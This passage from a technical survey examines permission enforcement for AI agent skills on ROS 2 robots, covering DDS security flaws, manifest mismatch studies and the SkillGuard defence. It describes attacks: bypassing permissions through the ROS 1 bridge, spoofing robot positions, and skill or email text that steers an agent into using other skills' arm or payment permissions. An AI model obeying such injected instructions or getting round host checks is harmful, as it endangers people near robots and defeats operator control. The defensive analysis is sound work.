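Such a policy allows whatever the software was doing when the tool took its snapshot, including anything it shouldn't have been doing. If the restocking skill was listening to the microphone at that moment, the draft will allow it to listen to the microphone. If the skill started listening only later, the log will show that it was correctly refused, but that entry will sit among many refusals that blocked something the robot needed. A developer who wants the robot working quickly may well allow them all.

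Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues recommend auditing the resulting draft. This method seems reasonable for software the operator already trusts. For a skill from an unfamiliar publisher, the operator could compare the draft with the publisher's manifest and question anything the skill used that was not listed there.

Wildcards can make a policy even broader. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues accept them as a compromise where names change during operation, such as when robots join and leave a fleet. White and Fazzari are more cautious, warning that because ROS 2 translates topics, services and actions into DDS topics, a pattern meant for some of these could also cover others.

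### Two skills behind one bridge

So far, this section has assumed that each skill has its own node and certificate. But an AI agent may instead reach the robot through a single bridge, a program that turns the agent's tool calls into ROS 2 messages. White and Arguedas explain that a participant can have only one security identity. All nodes that share a participant must therefore share one combined set of permissions.

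Suppose the restocking skill and the person-following skill both use the bridge. If *G*₁ and *G*₂ are their grants, the bridge needs

*G*bridge = *G*₁ ∪ *G*₂

or one of the skills won't work. The result looks like this:

| Command | Restocking grant | Following grant | Bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the arm | Yes | No | Allowed |
| Drive the wheels | No | Yes | Allowed |
| Read the depth camera | No | Yes | Allowed |
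| Change motor settings | No | No | Refused |

If the restocking skill causes the agent to send a driving command, ROS 2 delivers it because it comes from the bridge, which has permission to drive. The operator never allowed the restocking skill to use the wheels, but ROS 2 has no record of that skill. Installing a third skill that opens doors would let the first two open doors as well. Either of the first two skills could also extend the arm while the robot is moving, a combination that neither skill's grant permits.

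An explicit denial doesn't solve this. In White and Fazzari's policy format, a denial in one node's profile overrides every permission for the same thing in the whole enclave. If the operator denies the restocking skill access to the wheels, the bridge loses access too, and the following skill stops working. If the operator leaves the denial out, both skills can drive.

The cleanest remedy is to run each skill's code as a separate process with its own enclave. Putting several enclaves in one process would not be enough because, as White and Arguedas note, code can access the memory of everything else in its process. Each process also needs its own user account, or one skill could read another's private key from the disk. Xia and colleagues found that ROS 2 ties enclaves only loosely to the nodes that use them, so a process that obtains another enclave's files can take over that enclave's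 permissions.

This doesn't work for a skill made up only of instructions for the model, since it has no process of its own. The bridge has to check each command against the right skill's grant before sending it, and ROS 2 provides no help in identifying that skill (premise 5). ROS 2's permissions would still limit what the bridge as a whole can do. Under the grants in the table, no skill could change the motor settings.

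Xia and colleagues showed in simulation that a node can bypass ROS 2 permissions through a different bridge, the one that connects ROS 2 to the original ROS. Many projects use this bridge to keep older software running. The original ROS has no access control, so a node barred from a camera's topics in ROS 2 could connect through the original ROS, and the bridge would relay its messages. The researchers read the camera's pictures and turned them upside down, even though the ROS 2 permissions were in force throughout.

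### What the permissions gave away

White and colleagues found that, under version 1.1 of DDS Security, participants sent each other their permissions files unencrypted while connecting. The signature protected the files from tampering, but anyone on the network could read them.

An observer could map much of the system without decrypting any messages by matching the topics that one participant could publish with those that another could read. ROS 2 developers tend to use standard topic names, so the observer could also use the files to guess which software a robot ran. Numbered names could help the observer estimate how many devices there were. If the observer saw files for alarms 3, 11 and 17, and these were a random sample, a standard estimate of the total would be 17 + 17/3 − 1, or about 22.

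White and colleagues tested the method on a simulated network of 36 nodes. From the first few seconds of traffic, they could identify which nodes an attacker would need to disable to isolate a chosen node. This does not let anyone send a forbidden command, so it is less serious than a failure of access control. But it shows that a list of permissions can be sensitive. For example, an operator might not want outsiders to learn which robot can unlock the stockroom.

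They also found two ordinary bugs in one vendor's DDS software by comparing it with a formal model of the standard. The software lacked one check on other participants' permissions, and its code for matching topic names had two inputs swapped. Either bug would have made a correctly signed permissions file allow more than its writer intended.

The most direct fix they proposed was to exchange permissions only after setting up an encrypted connection, which might add a round trip. A compromised participant could still collect the permissions files of every participant it connected to. Replacing the topic names with keyed hashes would take fewer than 60 lines of code in one DDS product, but an attacker who knew the standard names could guess many of them. An operator can check whether a robot still has the problem by recording its network traffic at start-up and searching it for topic names.

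### Access that outlives its withdrawal

In 2022 Deng, Xu and colleagues published more serious findings in *On the (In)Security of Secure ROS2*. They built a formal model of how ROS 2 handles permissions and used a program to search it for violations of security requirements drawn from ROS 2's own threat model. The search led them to four flaws in the releases they examined.

Two of the flaws leaked information. The other two let a participant keep access after the operator had withdrawn it. In one, issuing a new permissions file did not cancel the old one, which still had a valid signature. In the other, a participant loaded its permissions only when it started, so changes had no effect while it kept running. Saltzer and Schroeder had warned against relying on the results of earlier checks in this way.

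The researchers tested the flaws in simulation and on three small wheeled robots in a mock warehouse. A robot they controlled kept its access to a second robot's location topic and published false positions there. The second robot hit walls and other robots when its obstacle avoidance was off. With obstacle avoidance on, it stopped working because the commands it received conflicted with what its sensors detected.

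The attacker in these tests controlled a whole robot, including its files, but a well-configured host gives a skill less power. The host should run the skill under an account that can't replace the enclave's files, and restart the skill's process whenever the operator reduces its permissions. With both precautions, the skill could exploit neither flaw.

The ROS 2 developers acknowledged the findings. Canonical's *ROS 2 Humble security* describes support for certificate revocation lists in the Humble release. According to Deng and colleagues' project page, *Secure SROS2*, revocation was added to the development version in July 2022. At the time, Deng and colleagues wrote that the documented method was manual and that no complete, automated solution existed.

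Revoking a certificate cancels an identity, so it is a clumsy way to take away one permission. To withdraw only a skill's access to the wheels, the operator would have to revoke the skill's certificate, then issue a new one with a narrower permissions file. The new certificate should also have a new name, because permissions files are tied to names and the old file would still match any certificate with the old name.

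Short validity periods would limit how long an old file stays useful. The sample file in ROS 2's access control tutorial is valid for ten years, from 2021 to 2031. A file that expired after a day would need replacing every day, and the host would have to restart the skill to be sure the new dates took effect. This routine might suit a shop robot that charges every night.

Deng and colleagues also built an alternative in which the recipients enforce the withdrawal. Senders encrypt each message for the permitted recipients only, and recipients discard messages from anyone not on their current list. As soon as the wheel driver received a new list without a skill on it, it could ignore that skill, whether or not the skill cooperated. The defence stopped the attacks when the researchers repeated them on the physical robots, but it would not stop a participant from flooding the network.

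### Turning it on

ROS 2's security is off by default, even if all six files are in place. ROS 2's *Setting up security* uses three settings, which give the location of the files, turn security on and enforce it. The values are case-sensitive, so typing `True` instead of `true` leaves security off.

The third setting is easy to overlook, but without it, a participant that can't find its security files starts anyway, with no protection. Fazzari notes that protected and unprotected participants don't communicate, so an unprotected skill could not command a protected wheel driver. But if the wheel driver lost its files in an update, it would start unprotected and accept commands from any other unprotected node. With the setting on `Enforce`, the driver would not start, and the operator would notice that the robot had stopped moving.

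There seem to be no public counts of how many working robots have these features turned on. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite an earlier survey of ROS users in which 73% said they had not invested enough in protecting their robots and only 26% said they had invested at all. The survey is weak evidence about robots in 2026, but high use is unlikely because the features are off by default. There is better evidence that the features are needed. In a 2025 study, Xia and colleagues found that 45 of 54 open-source ROS 2 projects on GitHub used packages from outside developers.

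Some operators may leave security off because they worry about performance. The permissions check happens when participants connect, so it should add little overhead to each message afterwards. Encryption and authentication apply to every message, and their overhead will depend on the robot's processor and on how much camera data it sends. An operator can measure the delay on /cmd_vel with security on and off before deciding.

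The May 2026 release of ROS 2 still uses DDS by default. ROS 2's *Release Lyrical Luth* lists the same top level of support for Zenoh, a way of carrying messages that isn't based on DDS. The DDS permissions files may not apply under Zenoh, so an operator who switches should test again that the robot refuses a forbidden command.

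## Permissions that are too broad or untrue

If the operator approves more than the task needs, a skill can do far too much even when the host enforces the grant perfectly. Premise 4 can fail this way because the manifest's format is too coarse or because the publisher requests too much. The manifest may also not match the code, in which case the operator is judging a false description.

| Fault | Example | Result on a host that enforces the manifest |
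|---|---|---|
| The format is too coarse | A skill only needs to lock a door, but one permission covers locking and unlocking | The skill can also unlock the door |
| The publisher asks for too much | A restocking skill requests the wheels | The skill can drive, if the operator approves |
| The manifest leaves something out | The restocking code drives the wheels, but the manifest doesn't list them | The host refuses to drive, and the skill may fail halfway through a job |

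### An auto-lock app that can unlock the door

The best evidence on coarse permissions for physical devices comes from smart homes. Samsung's SmartThings platform let outside developers write apps for locks, ovens, alarms and other devices. *Security Analysis of Emerging Smart Home Applications* (Fernandes, Jung and Prakash, 2016) examined 499 of the 521 apps available in July 2015. The apps ran on Samsung's servers, where the researchers couldn't observe them, so they analysed the source code with a program they had written and inspected it by hand.

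SmartThings grouped a device's commands and readings into capabilities. The lock capability contained the commands `lock` and `unlock` and the lock's current state. An app that locks the door after 9 p.m. needs only `lock`, but its developer couldn't request that command alone, as The Conversation's *Security risks in the age of smart homes* explains. An attacker who misused `lock` could shut the family out, but with access to `unlock` they could also let in a burglar.

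For each app, the researchers calculated

overprivilege = {commands and readings requested} − {commands and readings used}

and found something left over in 55% of the apps. This percentage measures how badly the permissions fitted the apps, and says less about danger. An app that never read the lock's state counted the same as one that never used `unlock`.

A second design flaw gave apps capabilities that they hadn't requested. When a user installed a battery monitor, SmartThings listed every device with a battery. If the user chose the door lock, the app could also lock it, unlock it and set new entry codes. The installation screen didn't show the user which capabilities the app was requesting. The researchers found that 42% of the apps had been granted capabilities they neither requested nor used, and developers had no way to avoid this. At least 68 apps were using such extra access to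 offer more features.

To show the danger, Fernandes and colleagues wrote a battery monitor that requested only the battery capability. It read a lock's entry codes as the user set them and sent them by text message. In the researchers' small survey of users, 91% said they would let a battery monitor check their smart lock, according to 9to5Google.

The researchers reported the flaws in December 2015, and an attacker could still read and reprogram a lock's code the following spring, according to *'Smart home' security flaws found in popular system* (2016), a University of Michigan press release. Samsung has since retired the software system that ran these apps, so these figures are historical. But ROS 2's permission to publish on /cmd_vel is just as coarse, because it covers every speed.

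### Grouping commands by risk

A separate permission for every command keeps access narrow, but gives users so many decisions that they make poor ones. In *Tyche*, Rahmati, Fernandes and colleagues (2018) tried a compromise for SmartThings, sorting each device's commands into low, medium and high risk. An app requested access to a device at one of these risk levels. Locking a door was medium risk and unlocking it was high risk, so an auto-lock app could request medium-risk access without being able to unlock the door.

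Three security researchers rated the risk of 146 SmartThings functions, and a clustering algorithm grouped their average ratings into the three levels. Ratings from online survey workers closely matched the researchers'. (The paper gives the number of workers as 400 in some places and 210 in another.) A compiler add-on enforced the levels by inserting a check before every device command in an app's code.

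When Rahmati and colleagues converted three existing apps to this system, the apps lost 60% of their access to high-risk operations and still worked. Three apps are too few to predict the effect on a whole store. The grouping is also flawed because it treats checking whether the door is locked as high-risk. An auto-lock app that makes this check first would need high-risk access, which includes `unlock`.

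On a robot, risk levels could help an operator notice the permissions that matter most, but the levels would have to depend on speed and force as well as the command.

### Narrow permissions in Nest, and none in Hue

*A Study of Data Store-based Home Automation* (Kafle, Moran and colleagues, 2019) examined two other platforms. Google's Nest stored the state of a home in shared variables, such as the thermostat's target temperature, and had separate permissions for reading and changing them. The researchers found that Nest enforced these permissions correctly.

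Several devices relied on a variable that recorded whether anyone was at home. The researchers broke into a TP-Link Kasa switch's app, which was allowed to change this variable, and set it to "home" while the user was away. The Nest security camera then stopped monitoring the empty house, even though the app had no permission to control the camera directly. A robot skill with permission to edit a shared map might similarly redirect the navigation software, even if it had no permission to drive.

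Users also had trouble learning what they were approving. Developers wrote their own explanations of their apps' permissions, and Kafle and colleagues found that these were often wrong or misleading. Google required some apps to ask the user before changing certain variables, but its reviewers didn't check the question's wording. A robot host can avoid this problem by generating the text from the manifest's fields. The operator would then read "may move the gripper at up to 0.5 metres per second" instead of the publisher's "gently tidies your shelves".

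The Philips Hue lighting system gave every authorised app the same access. An app could remove other apps, or add new ones without the user pressing the button on the Hue hub meant to authorise them. Google began winding down the Nest programme in 2019, and Hue has since released a new version of its interface for apps, so neither result describes a current product.

### Publishers who ask for more than they need

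A precise format doesn't stop a publisher from requesting too much. Felt and colleagues found that about a third of 940 Android apps held permissions they didn't use, according to Fernandes and colleagues. Developer confusion was a major cause.

AI skills show a similar pattern. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) profiled 6,309 skills from two marketplaces, ClawHub and skillsmp, between July and August 2026. The sample excluded the most popular skills, which already receive scrutiny, and those that nobody used. A language model read every file in each package and inferred what the skill could do. The researchers also ran nearly all the skills in an isolated environment.

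Authors of these skills can list tools in a header at the top of the instructions. This looks like a permission list but works differently, because the agent stops asking for confirmation before using a listed tool and can still use all the others. Of the 6,061 skills with a readable header, only 770 listed any tools. Those lists compared with the packages as follows:

| Compared with what the package could do, the list | Skills | Share |
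|---|---|---|
| Matched | 166 | 22% |
| Only left things out | 300 | 39% |
| Only included unneeded things | 147 | 19% |
| Did both | 157 | 20% |

304 skills, or 39%, listed permissions they didn't need. When an agent treats the list as pre-approval, each unneeded entry removes a confirmation prompt. Skill authors most often overstated their need to read files. They tended to leave out network and shell access, perhaps because these are harder to recognise as permissions.

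More of the lists understated what the package does than overstated it, the reverse of what researchers found on phones. Pandey and colleagues attribute this to enforcement. An Android app can't use a permission it hasn't requested, so developers soon notice when they have requested too little but not when they have requested too much. Skill authors don't face this pressure because their lists don't restrict anything. If robot hosts start enforcing manifests, publishers will probably start requesting too many permissions.

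Comparing the manifest with the code can reveal a permission that the code never uses, but not one that the code uses for something outside the skill's purpose. If the restocking skill requests the microphone and its code records customers' conversations, the manifest matches the code, and someone still has to ask why stacking shelves requires a microphone. AgentBound's generated manifests have the same limitation, because a model that drafts a manifest from the code will include permissions for whatever the code does.

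### What skills declare and what they do

Wu, Li and Liu (2026), in *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills*, made a much larger comparison, covering 49,943 skills from the OpenClaw registry. All three work for Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products for AI agents. They used a list of 29 capabilities, such as reading files, sending data over the network and overriding the agent's instructions. For each skill, they compared

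- *D*, the capabilities that its description and other metadata declare
- *A*, the capabilities that its code and instructions actually contain

Undeclared capabilities are *A* \ *D*, meaning those in *A* but not in *D*. Unused declarations are *D* \ *A*. If a skill's description mentions only fetching web pages but its code also reads a password file, reading that file belongs to *A* \ *D*. Conventional code analysis found some of the capabilities, and a language model found others in the text.

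By the researchers' main count, 80% of the skills had at least one mismatch. The share rises to 91% if skills with the same name count separately and mismatches outside the common patterns are included. Of about 251,000 mismatches, 135,000 were undeclared capabilities and the rest were unused declarations. Unit 42's *Trust No Skill*, a summary of the same work, describes the unused declarations as almost always harmless leftovers from templates.

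These percentages are high partly because *D* comes from ordinary descriptions as well as formal fields. If a developer writes "checks the weather" and doesn't mention that the skill also reads a settings file, that counts as a mismatch. The study shows that descriptions are a poor guide to what a skill can do, but most of the developers hadn't filled in and signed a false permission list.

Wu and colleagues then used fixed rules and a language model to estimate the intent behind about 164,000 of the mismatches. They attributed 81.1% to oversight and 18.9% to malice, and estimated that 8.8% of all the skills were malicious. The share of mismatches attributed to malice ranged from 10% for undeclared file access to 96% for undeclared attempts to control the agent through text. In one such attempt, a supposed messaging tool's metadata contained instructions for the agent to use the tool for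 every question and send each exchange through a background script.

The estimates of malice are the weakest part of the study, because nobody checked the intent labels by hand. The analysis also didn't record where a skill sends data, so it can't distinguish sending a key to the service that issued it from sending it to a thief. Pandey and colleagues judged 5.4% of their skills malicious or suspicious, but gave no separate figure for skills with inaccurate lists. About a third of the skills with signs of a threat were openly published as hacking tools. Liu and colleagues had used a stricter test and confirmed far fewer skills as malicious. All three studies found that most skills come from people who mean no harm.

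Comparing declarations with code seems to help find malicious skills. Wu and colleagues tested their method on 44 real malicious skills and caught 28, while the same language model caught 14 without the comparison. The method still missed more than a third, so an operator shouldn't treat a clean result as a reason to grant more permissions.

None of these numbers shows what the skills could do on a host with strict limits. *After the Party* (2026), a study of ClawHub, points out that the same skill text can have different powers on different hosts. If a host enforces the manifest, an honest publisher who forgot to list a permission has an incentive to add it, and the operator has to make sure the publisher doesn't request every permission instead.

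### Why asking people is not enough

Someone still has to decide whether a request is reasonable, and on phones the user decided. Early versions of Android showed the full list of permissions before installation, and the user could either accept them all or not install the app.

In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 Android users online and observed 25 more in a laboratory to test whether they noticed and understood app permissions. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions during installation. Of the survey respondents, 3% correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. A robot operator has more at stake than someone installing a phone game and may read more carefully, but would also have to understand reference frames and forces in newtons.

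In 2015, Android 6.0 began asking for sensitive permissions while an app was running, usually when the app first needed them. A request for the camera makes more sense just after the user taps a button to take a photo, and the user can refuse it and still use the rest of the app.

Asking users for approval during operation works less well for machines that are supposed to run unattended. *Cross-App Interference Threats in Smart Homes* (2018) criticises a SmartThings security system that asked users to approve actions as they happened. The requests defeated the purpose of automation, and SmartThings gave each piece of an app's code only 20 seconds to run, so a slow answer could make it fail. A robot may also have to wait for an answer in an unsafe position, such as holding a bottle over someone's foot.

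Another approach is to treat the user's own action as permission. A remote-control app could unlock the door only when the user presses "unlock". This suits a robot that someone is steering, but not an auto-lock app, which has to work while everyone is asleep.

Frequent questions also tire people. If the restocking skill places 150 items an hour and the host asks before each opening of the gripper, the operator gets a question every 24 seconds. Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, argues that people who are asked this often approve everything, and the check becomes a formality. Metere didn't measure how quickly this happens, but the argument is plausible, and it fits the low attention Felt and colleagues found even when Android asked only once.

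### Four levels of verification

Metere's remedy is to ask less often about skills that someone has checked. The operator's organisation assigns each skill one of four verification levels before the agent starts, and the agent can't raise that level. A valid signature alone doesn't raise a skill above the lowest level.

| Level | Evidence | When the host asks a person |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | None | Before every irreversible action |
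| Declared | A trusted reviewer has examined the skill and vouches for its manifest | Before irreversible actions outside the manifest |
| Tested | The skill has also passed a test with hostile agents | As for "declared" |
| Formal | A computer has checked a proof that the skill stays within its manifest | As for "declared" |

The number of questions drops most at "declared", where the only evidence is a reviewer's word. At higher levels there is more evidence, and the host starts comparing its log with what changed, but the number of questions doesn't fall any further. For a robot arm, an operator might reasonably keep asking until the skill has passed its tests.

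The paper is also inconsistent about actions outside the manifest. In one place the host refuses them, and in another a person may approve them. Only the first rule is default deny. Under the second, a tired operator could allow a restocking skill to use the robot's wheels.

Metere calls an action irreversible if the host can't restore the previous state by itself. The host can undo a change to a file if it kept a copy, but it can't unsend an email. By this definition, nearly every robot movement is irreversible, because moving an arm back doesn't undo a collision. An unverified robot skill would therefore trigger questions almost constantly, unless the operator tried it first in a simulator or an empty room.

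#### What the test checks

To reach the "tested" level, a skill must run alongside AI agents whose instructions push them towards destructive actions, such as deleting files. Afterwards, a program compares the changed files with the log of approved actions. The two must match, with no unlogged changes and no log entries for changes that didn't happen.

In 27,000 simulated runs, this comparison caught every fault that Metere inserted and raised no false alarms. But the faults were all of the four kinds that the comparison is designed to catch, such as a change missing from the log, which makes the result less impressive.

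The comparison covers the type of action and its target but not the values. If the host approves adding one line to a file and the agent adds a different line, the run still passes. With the same test on a robot, the host could approve moving the arm at 0.2 metres per second, and a run in which the arm moved at 1.5 metres per second could pass. A robot version would need to log the measured speed, position and force and compare them with the approved values.

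### Proving that a skill stays within its manifest

When Metere proposed the four levels, nobody had a method for reaching the highest one. Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, offers one. If *D* is the set of capabilities in the manifest and *E* the set of capabilities that appear when the skill runs, the aim is to prove that

*E* ⊆ *D*

The proof that the skill does nothing outside its manifest treats the skill's scripts separately from the language model, because a program can analyse a script's code but can't predict what a language model will request.

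1. **Analyse the scripts.** A program works out everything each script could do, without running it, and compares the result with the manifest. If it can't tell, for example because a script builds new code and runs it, it assumes that the script could do anything, and the proof fails.
2. **Restrict the model.** The host's only route for tool calls accepts capabilities in *D* and rejects all others.
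3. **Search for gaps in the log.** A solver looks for any sequence of up to 100 tool calls in which something changes without an approved entry in the log.

Metere's worked example is a skill that summarises web pages. Its manifest declares access to one website and permission to read a cache folder. The first step shows that the script also writes to that folder, so the operator must add the permission or change the script.

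#### What the proof assumes

The proof treats the language model as an adversary that might request anything at any time. This is sensible because the proof remains valid if a skill's text tricks the model or the operator switches models. But it depends entirely on the host, which must intercept every tool call before it takes effect (premise 3) and be free of relevant bugs.

The proof has a gap in its wording. Metere defines *E* to include requests that the host refuses, so an adversarial model could break *E* ⊆ *D* by requesting an undeclared capability, even though the refused request has no effect. The argument still supports a weaker and more useful claim, that no undeclared tool call takes effect.

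The published software also falls short of the method. The first step needs an analyser that never misses anything a script could do, but the default one searches the code for known text patterns, so it could miss an unusual way of opening a network connection. The third step enumerates sequences instead of using a solver. Metere describes enumeration as practical for up to ten capabilities and eight calls, or about 214 million (11⁸) sequences. The worked example has three capabilities and 100 calls, which would give about 10⁶⁰ (4¹⁰⁰) sequences. The method may well be sound with better tools, but a certificate from the default software is weaker evidence than the word "proof" suggests.

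A robot's permissions can also include numeric limits, such as a maximum speed. The analysis can track ranges of values, so it could in principle prove that a script never requests more than 0.25 metres per second. But if the speed comes from a trained model, the analysis can't determine from the script the largest value the model might produce. The publisher could solve this by adding a line that caps the speed just before the script sends it, which is much easier to analyse.

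Even a perfect proof that *E* ⊆ *D* would not show whether the manifest lists more permissions than the skill needs. If *D* contains every capability the robot has, *E* ⊆ *D* is true of any skill.

### Trimming a grant after installation

An operator can look for excess permissions by applying the SmartThings calculation to a working robot. The host already checks every command, so it can log which permissions the skill uses and the highest values it requests. After a month, the operator calculates

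excess = {permissions granted} − {permissions used}

Suppose the grant allows the restocking skill 40 newtons of grip force, but the skill has never requested more than 25. The box extends 0.9 metres forward, but the skill has never moved the gripper more than 0.8 metres forward. The operator could lower the force limit to 30 newtons and shorten the box to 0.85 metres. This doesn't require access to the code, so it also works for skills that contain trained models.

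The log only shows what the skill has done so far. A malicious skill could use permissions it doesn't need just to keep them, and a legitimate one may need some permissions very rarely, such as full gripper force for the heavy bottles that arrive before Christmas. A limit that is too tight could make the robot drop goods, so the operator should test the narrower grant with the heaviest goods and nobody nearby.

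## Skills that act through the agent's other permissions

Premise 5, that the host knows which skill caused each command, is hardest to meet for a text-only skill, because the agent reads the text and sends the commands itself, using the permissions it holds for all its skills.

### The compiler that overwrote a billing file

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an early version of this problem, which arose about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code, was stored in a system directory called SYSX and had permission to write there so that it could record usage statistics. Users could choose a file to receive debugging output. When a user chose `(SYSX)BILL`, the billing file, the compiler overwrote it with the debugging output.

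The user had no permission to change the billing file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the change. UT Austin's *The Confused Deputy*, a lecture on the case, points out that the compiler had two sources of authority, its own and the user's. The operating system's check didn't distinguish between them.

*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) gives a general definition. If *U* is the user, *D* the deputy and *p* a permission, a confused deputy occurs when

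*p* ∉ Priv(*U*), *p* ∈ Priv(*D*), and *D* uses *p* as a consequence of *U*'s request.

"The Confused Deputy" attributes the problem to the separation of designation from authorisation, which lets a user name a file without proving a right to use it. A capability, in the older sense of the word, both names the file and proves that right. If the compiler had required a key to the debugging file instead of its name, this user could not have supplied the billing file, because they had no key to it.

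### When the deputy is a language model

An AI agent gets its requests from its context, which is all the text the model reads before choosing an action. According to *Silent Egress* (2026), the ambiguity here differs from the one in Hardy's compiler, which had no way to determine whose authority to use. An agent may misjudge what its user wanted, because it can't reliably tell the user's request from instructions in a web page it has fetched. The model's decisions are also probabilistic, as *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out, so ten harmless test runs don't rule out harm in a later one.

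A skill has more influence over an agent than a web page does. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Secure Agent Skills* that agents load the name and description of every installed skill into the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model treats as authoritative. When a skill seems relevant, the agent reads the rest of its text and gives it similar authority. Some defences teach models to trust the system prompt over other text, but they don't help when the model already trusts the malicious text.

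*Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (2026) points out that an attacker who writes such a skill needs no new permissions, because the agent's existing ones are enough. The list of tools in the skill's header may not restrain it. Li and colleagues note that Claude Code takes the list into account when authorising tools, while Anthropic's kit for building other agents ignores it.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) proposes checking the permissions of whoever gave the command. If an employee without access to the salary database asks for everyone's salaries, the agent should refuse, even if the agent itself has access. This check wouldn't stop a malicious skill on a robot whose operator has permission to use everything. The host would also have to check the permissions of the skill whose text influenced the agent.

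### An arm movement from a camera-only skill

Suppose the operator of the shop's robot adds a stock-counting skill that consists only of text. Its manifest requests only the front camera. Its instructions tell the robot to move the front row aside before counting, so that it doesn't miss hidden items.

1. A shop worker asks the robot to count the bottles.
2. The agent reads the counting instructions and decides to clear the front row.
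3. The counting skill has no tool for moving things, so the agent calls the restocking skill's arm tool.
4. The host checks the restocking grant. The target is inside the permitted box, and the speed of 0.2 metres per second is below the limit of 0.25.
5. The host allows the command, and the arm pushes bottles towards the edge of the shelf.

The publisher might be malicious, or might have written the instructions for a human stocktaker. Either way, the skill has used a robot arm that its manifest never mentioned. The skill corresponds to the user in Hardy's example, and the agent to the compiler.

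The limits in the restocking grant still apply, so the arm can't leave the box or exceed 0.25 metres per second. But an operator who approved a camera-only skill had no reason to expect it to move anything. The harm a text-only skill can cause depends on everything the agent is allowed to do with its other skills.

Issuing tokens for the arm wouldn't solve this by itself. The agent would hold the restocking skill's token and could use it while following the counting skill's text. As *Proof-of-Continuity* notes, holding a token doesn't show that its use follows from the request it was meant for.

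### Whose manifest should apply?

The host in this example applied the manifest of the skill that supplied the tool. There are several alternatives:

| Rule | Result in the example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Charge the command to every skill in the context | The arm moves, and the log names both skills | Harmless skills come under suspicion |
| Allow only what all loaded skills share | The host refuses | A camera-only skill disables the arm |
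| Load one skill at a time | The agent has no arm tool while counting | Jobs that need two skills become awkward |
| Track where each instruction came from | The host refuses if it identifies the source | No reliable way to do this inside a model |

Attributing each command to every skill in the agent's context helps mainly after an accident. If bottles fall only on days when the counting skill is loaded, the operator has reason to suspect that skill. But the context includes at least a description of every installed skill, so on a robot with five skills, a strict log would list all five beside every command.

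**Allowing only what the skills share** would prevent the accident. If *G*₁ to *G*ₙ are the grants of the loaded skills, the agent may use

*G*₁ ∩ *G*₂ ∩ … ∩ *G*ₙ

For the restocking and counting skills, the intersection is {arm, gripper, camera} ∩ {camera} = {camera}. The robot can no longer restock, and a skill with an empty manifest would take away the camera too. The host could apply the rule only to skills whose full text the agent has read, but then a malicious publisher could put the instructions in the skill's description. Li and colleagues note that a description can influence the agent even if the user never activates the skill.

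**Loading one skill at a time** is more practical. To run a counting skill, for example, the host starts the agent with an empty context and adds only that skill's text and the camera tool. Developers can request a separate context with the skill format's optional `context: fork` field, but hosts don't have to provide one.

The difficulty comes when one skill needs another's results. If the counting agent reports "three bottles left, clear the front row first", the restocking agent may clear the row. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this as a confused deputy between agents, and warns that language models tend to trust what other agents send them. The host could reduce the risk by passing on only a shelf number and a count instead of free text. It would also have to stop the counting skill from writing to the agent's memory.

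**Tracking instructions** works better between programs than inside a model. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise invoices from an inbox. One email contains instructions to make a payment. The agent passes them to a finance agent without mentioning that the user's request was read-only, and the payment goes through. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) would require cryptographic evidence linking the authority at each step to what a human granted. If that evidence included the read-only limit, the payment service could refuse the payment.

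The model has no comparable record. It processes all the text together, and one command may depend on sentences from two skills. The host could ask the model which skill it was following, but the malicious text could influence that answer too. A cautious host would have to assume that everything in the context contributed, and would again allow only the permissions that all the skills share.

*SkillScope* (2026) checks whether the user's current task permits and needs an action, so the host doesn't have to identify which skill prompted it. Counting bottles doesn't normally require an arm, so the host could refuse the movement. If the worker had asked the robot to tidy the shelf, though, the task would need the arm, and the counting skill's text could still misdirect it.

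A shop could use a simpler version of this idea. The operator could define a "count" job that enables only the camera and a "restock" job that also enables the arm. If workers chose the job on a screen outside the agent's control, no skill's text could change the choice.

### SkillGuard

*SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a permission system specifically for skills. It separates a skill's influence on the context, meaning how its text affects the model's reasoning, from the actions that follow, and its manifests can cover both. For example, loading outside instructions into the context and deleting a file are separate permissions.

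The permissions fall into eight groups: storage, code repositories, networks, running programs, hardware, system settings, secrets, and the agent's own tools and policies. Most have one of three protection levels, "normal", "dangerous" or "system". Reading source code is "normal", running it is "dangerous", and recording from a microphone is "system". Reading secrets has a separate level, "redact". In a sample of 1,260 skills, the groups covered 99.93% of the resources the researchers looked for. The hardware group includes cameras, microphones, screens and input devices but no motors, so a robot host would have to add those.

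#### How it checks a command

When the agent loads a skill, SkillGuard adds the permissions in its manifest to a pool for the current session. Before each tool call, it works out which permission the call needs and looks for a matching entry in the pool. Each entry specifies whether to allow the call, deny it or ask the user, and can include constraints, such as access to one folder only. The user can approve a call once or for the whole session, but approval doesn't loosen the constraints. SkillGuard then logs the decision and the policy behind it.

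A single shell command can do many things, so SkillGuard has a second AI agent read the command and any local scripts it runs, and list the permissions they need. If this analysis fails, SkillGuard blocks the command. The paper is less clear about permissions that no manifest lists. In one passage SkillGuard asks the user, and in another it blocks the action.

The shared pool has the same weakness as a shared ROS 2 bridge. If the counting text led the agent to move the arm, SkillGuard would find the restocking skill's entry and allow the command. The log would correctly show that the restocking skill's manifest permitted the movement, but an investigator could easily conclude that the restocking skill caused it. SkillGuard can ask for permission before the counting text enters the context, but after that the text can influence any permitted action.

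#### How many attacks it stopped

The researchers tested SkillGuard with skills to which someone had added malicious instructions. In "contextual" attacks these were woven into the skill's normal text, and in "obvious" attacks they stood apart from it. There are two sets of results:

| Version of the paper | Attack | Success without SkillGuard | Success with SkillGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier, with 315 skills in the permission survey | Contextual | 32.4% | 23.0% |
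| Earlier | Obvious | 25.6% | 16.7% |
| Later, with 1,260 skills in the survey | Contextual | 35.3% | 20.7% |
| Later | Obvious | 36.7% | 18.0% |

The version dated 13 July 2026 supersedes the earlier one. According to its figures, SkillGuard cut successful contextual attacks by about 41% and successful obvious attacks by about 51%.

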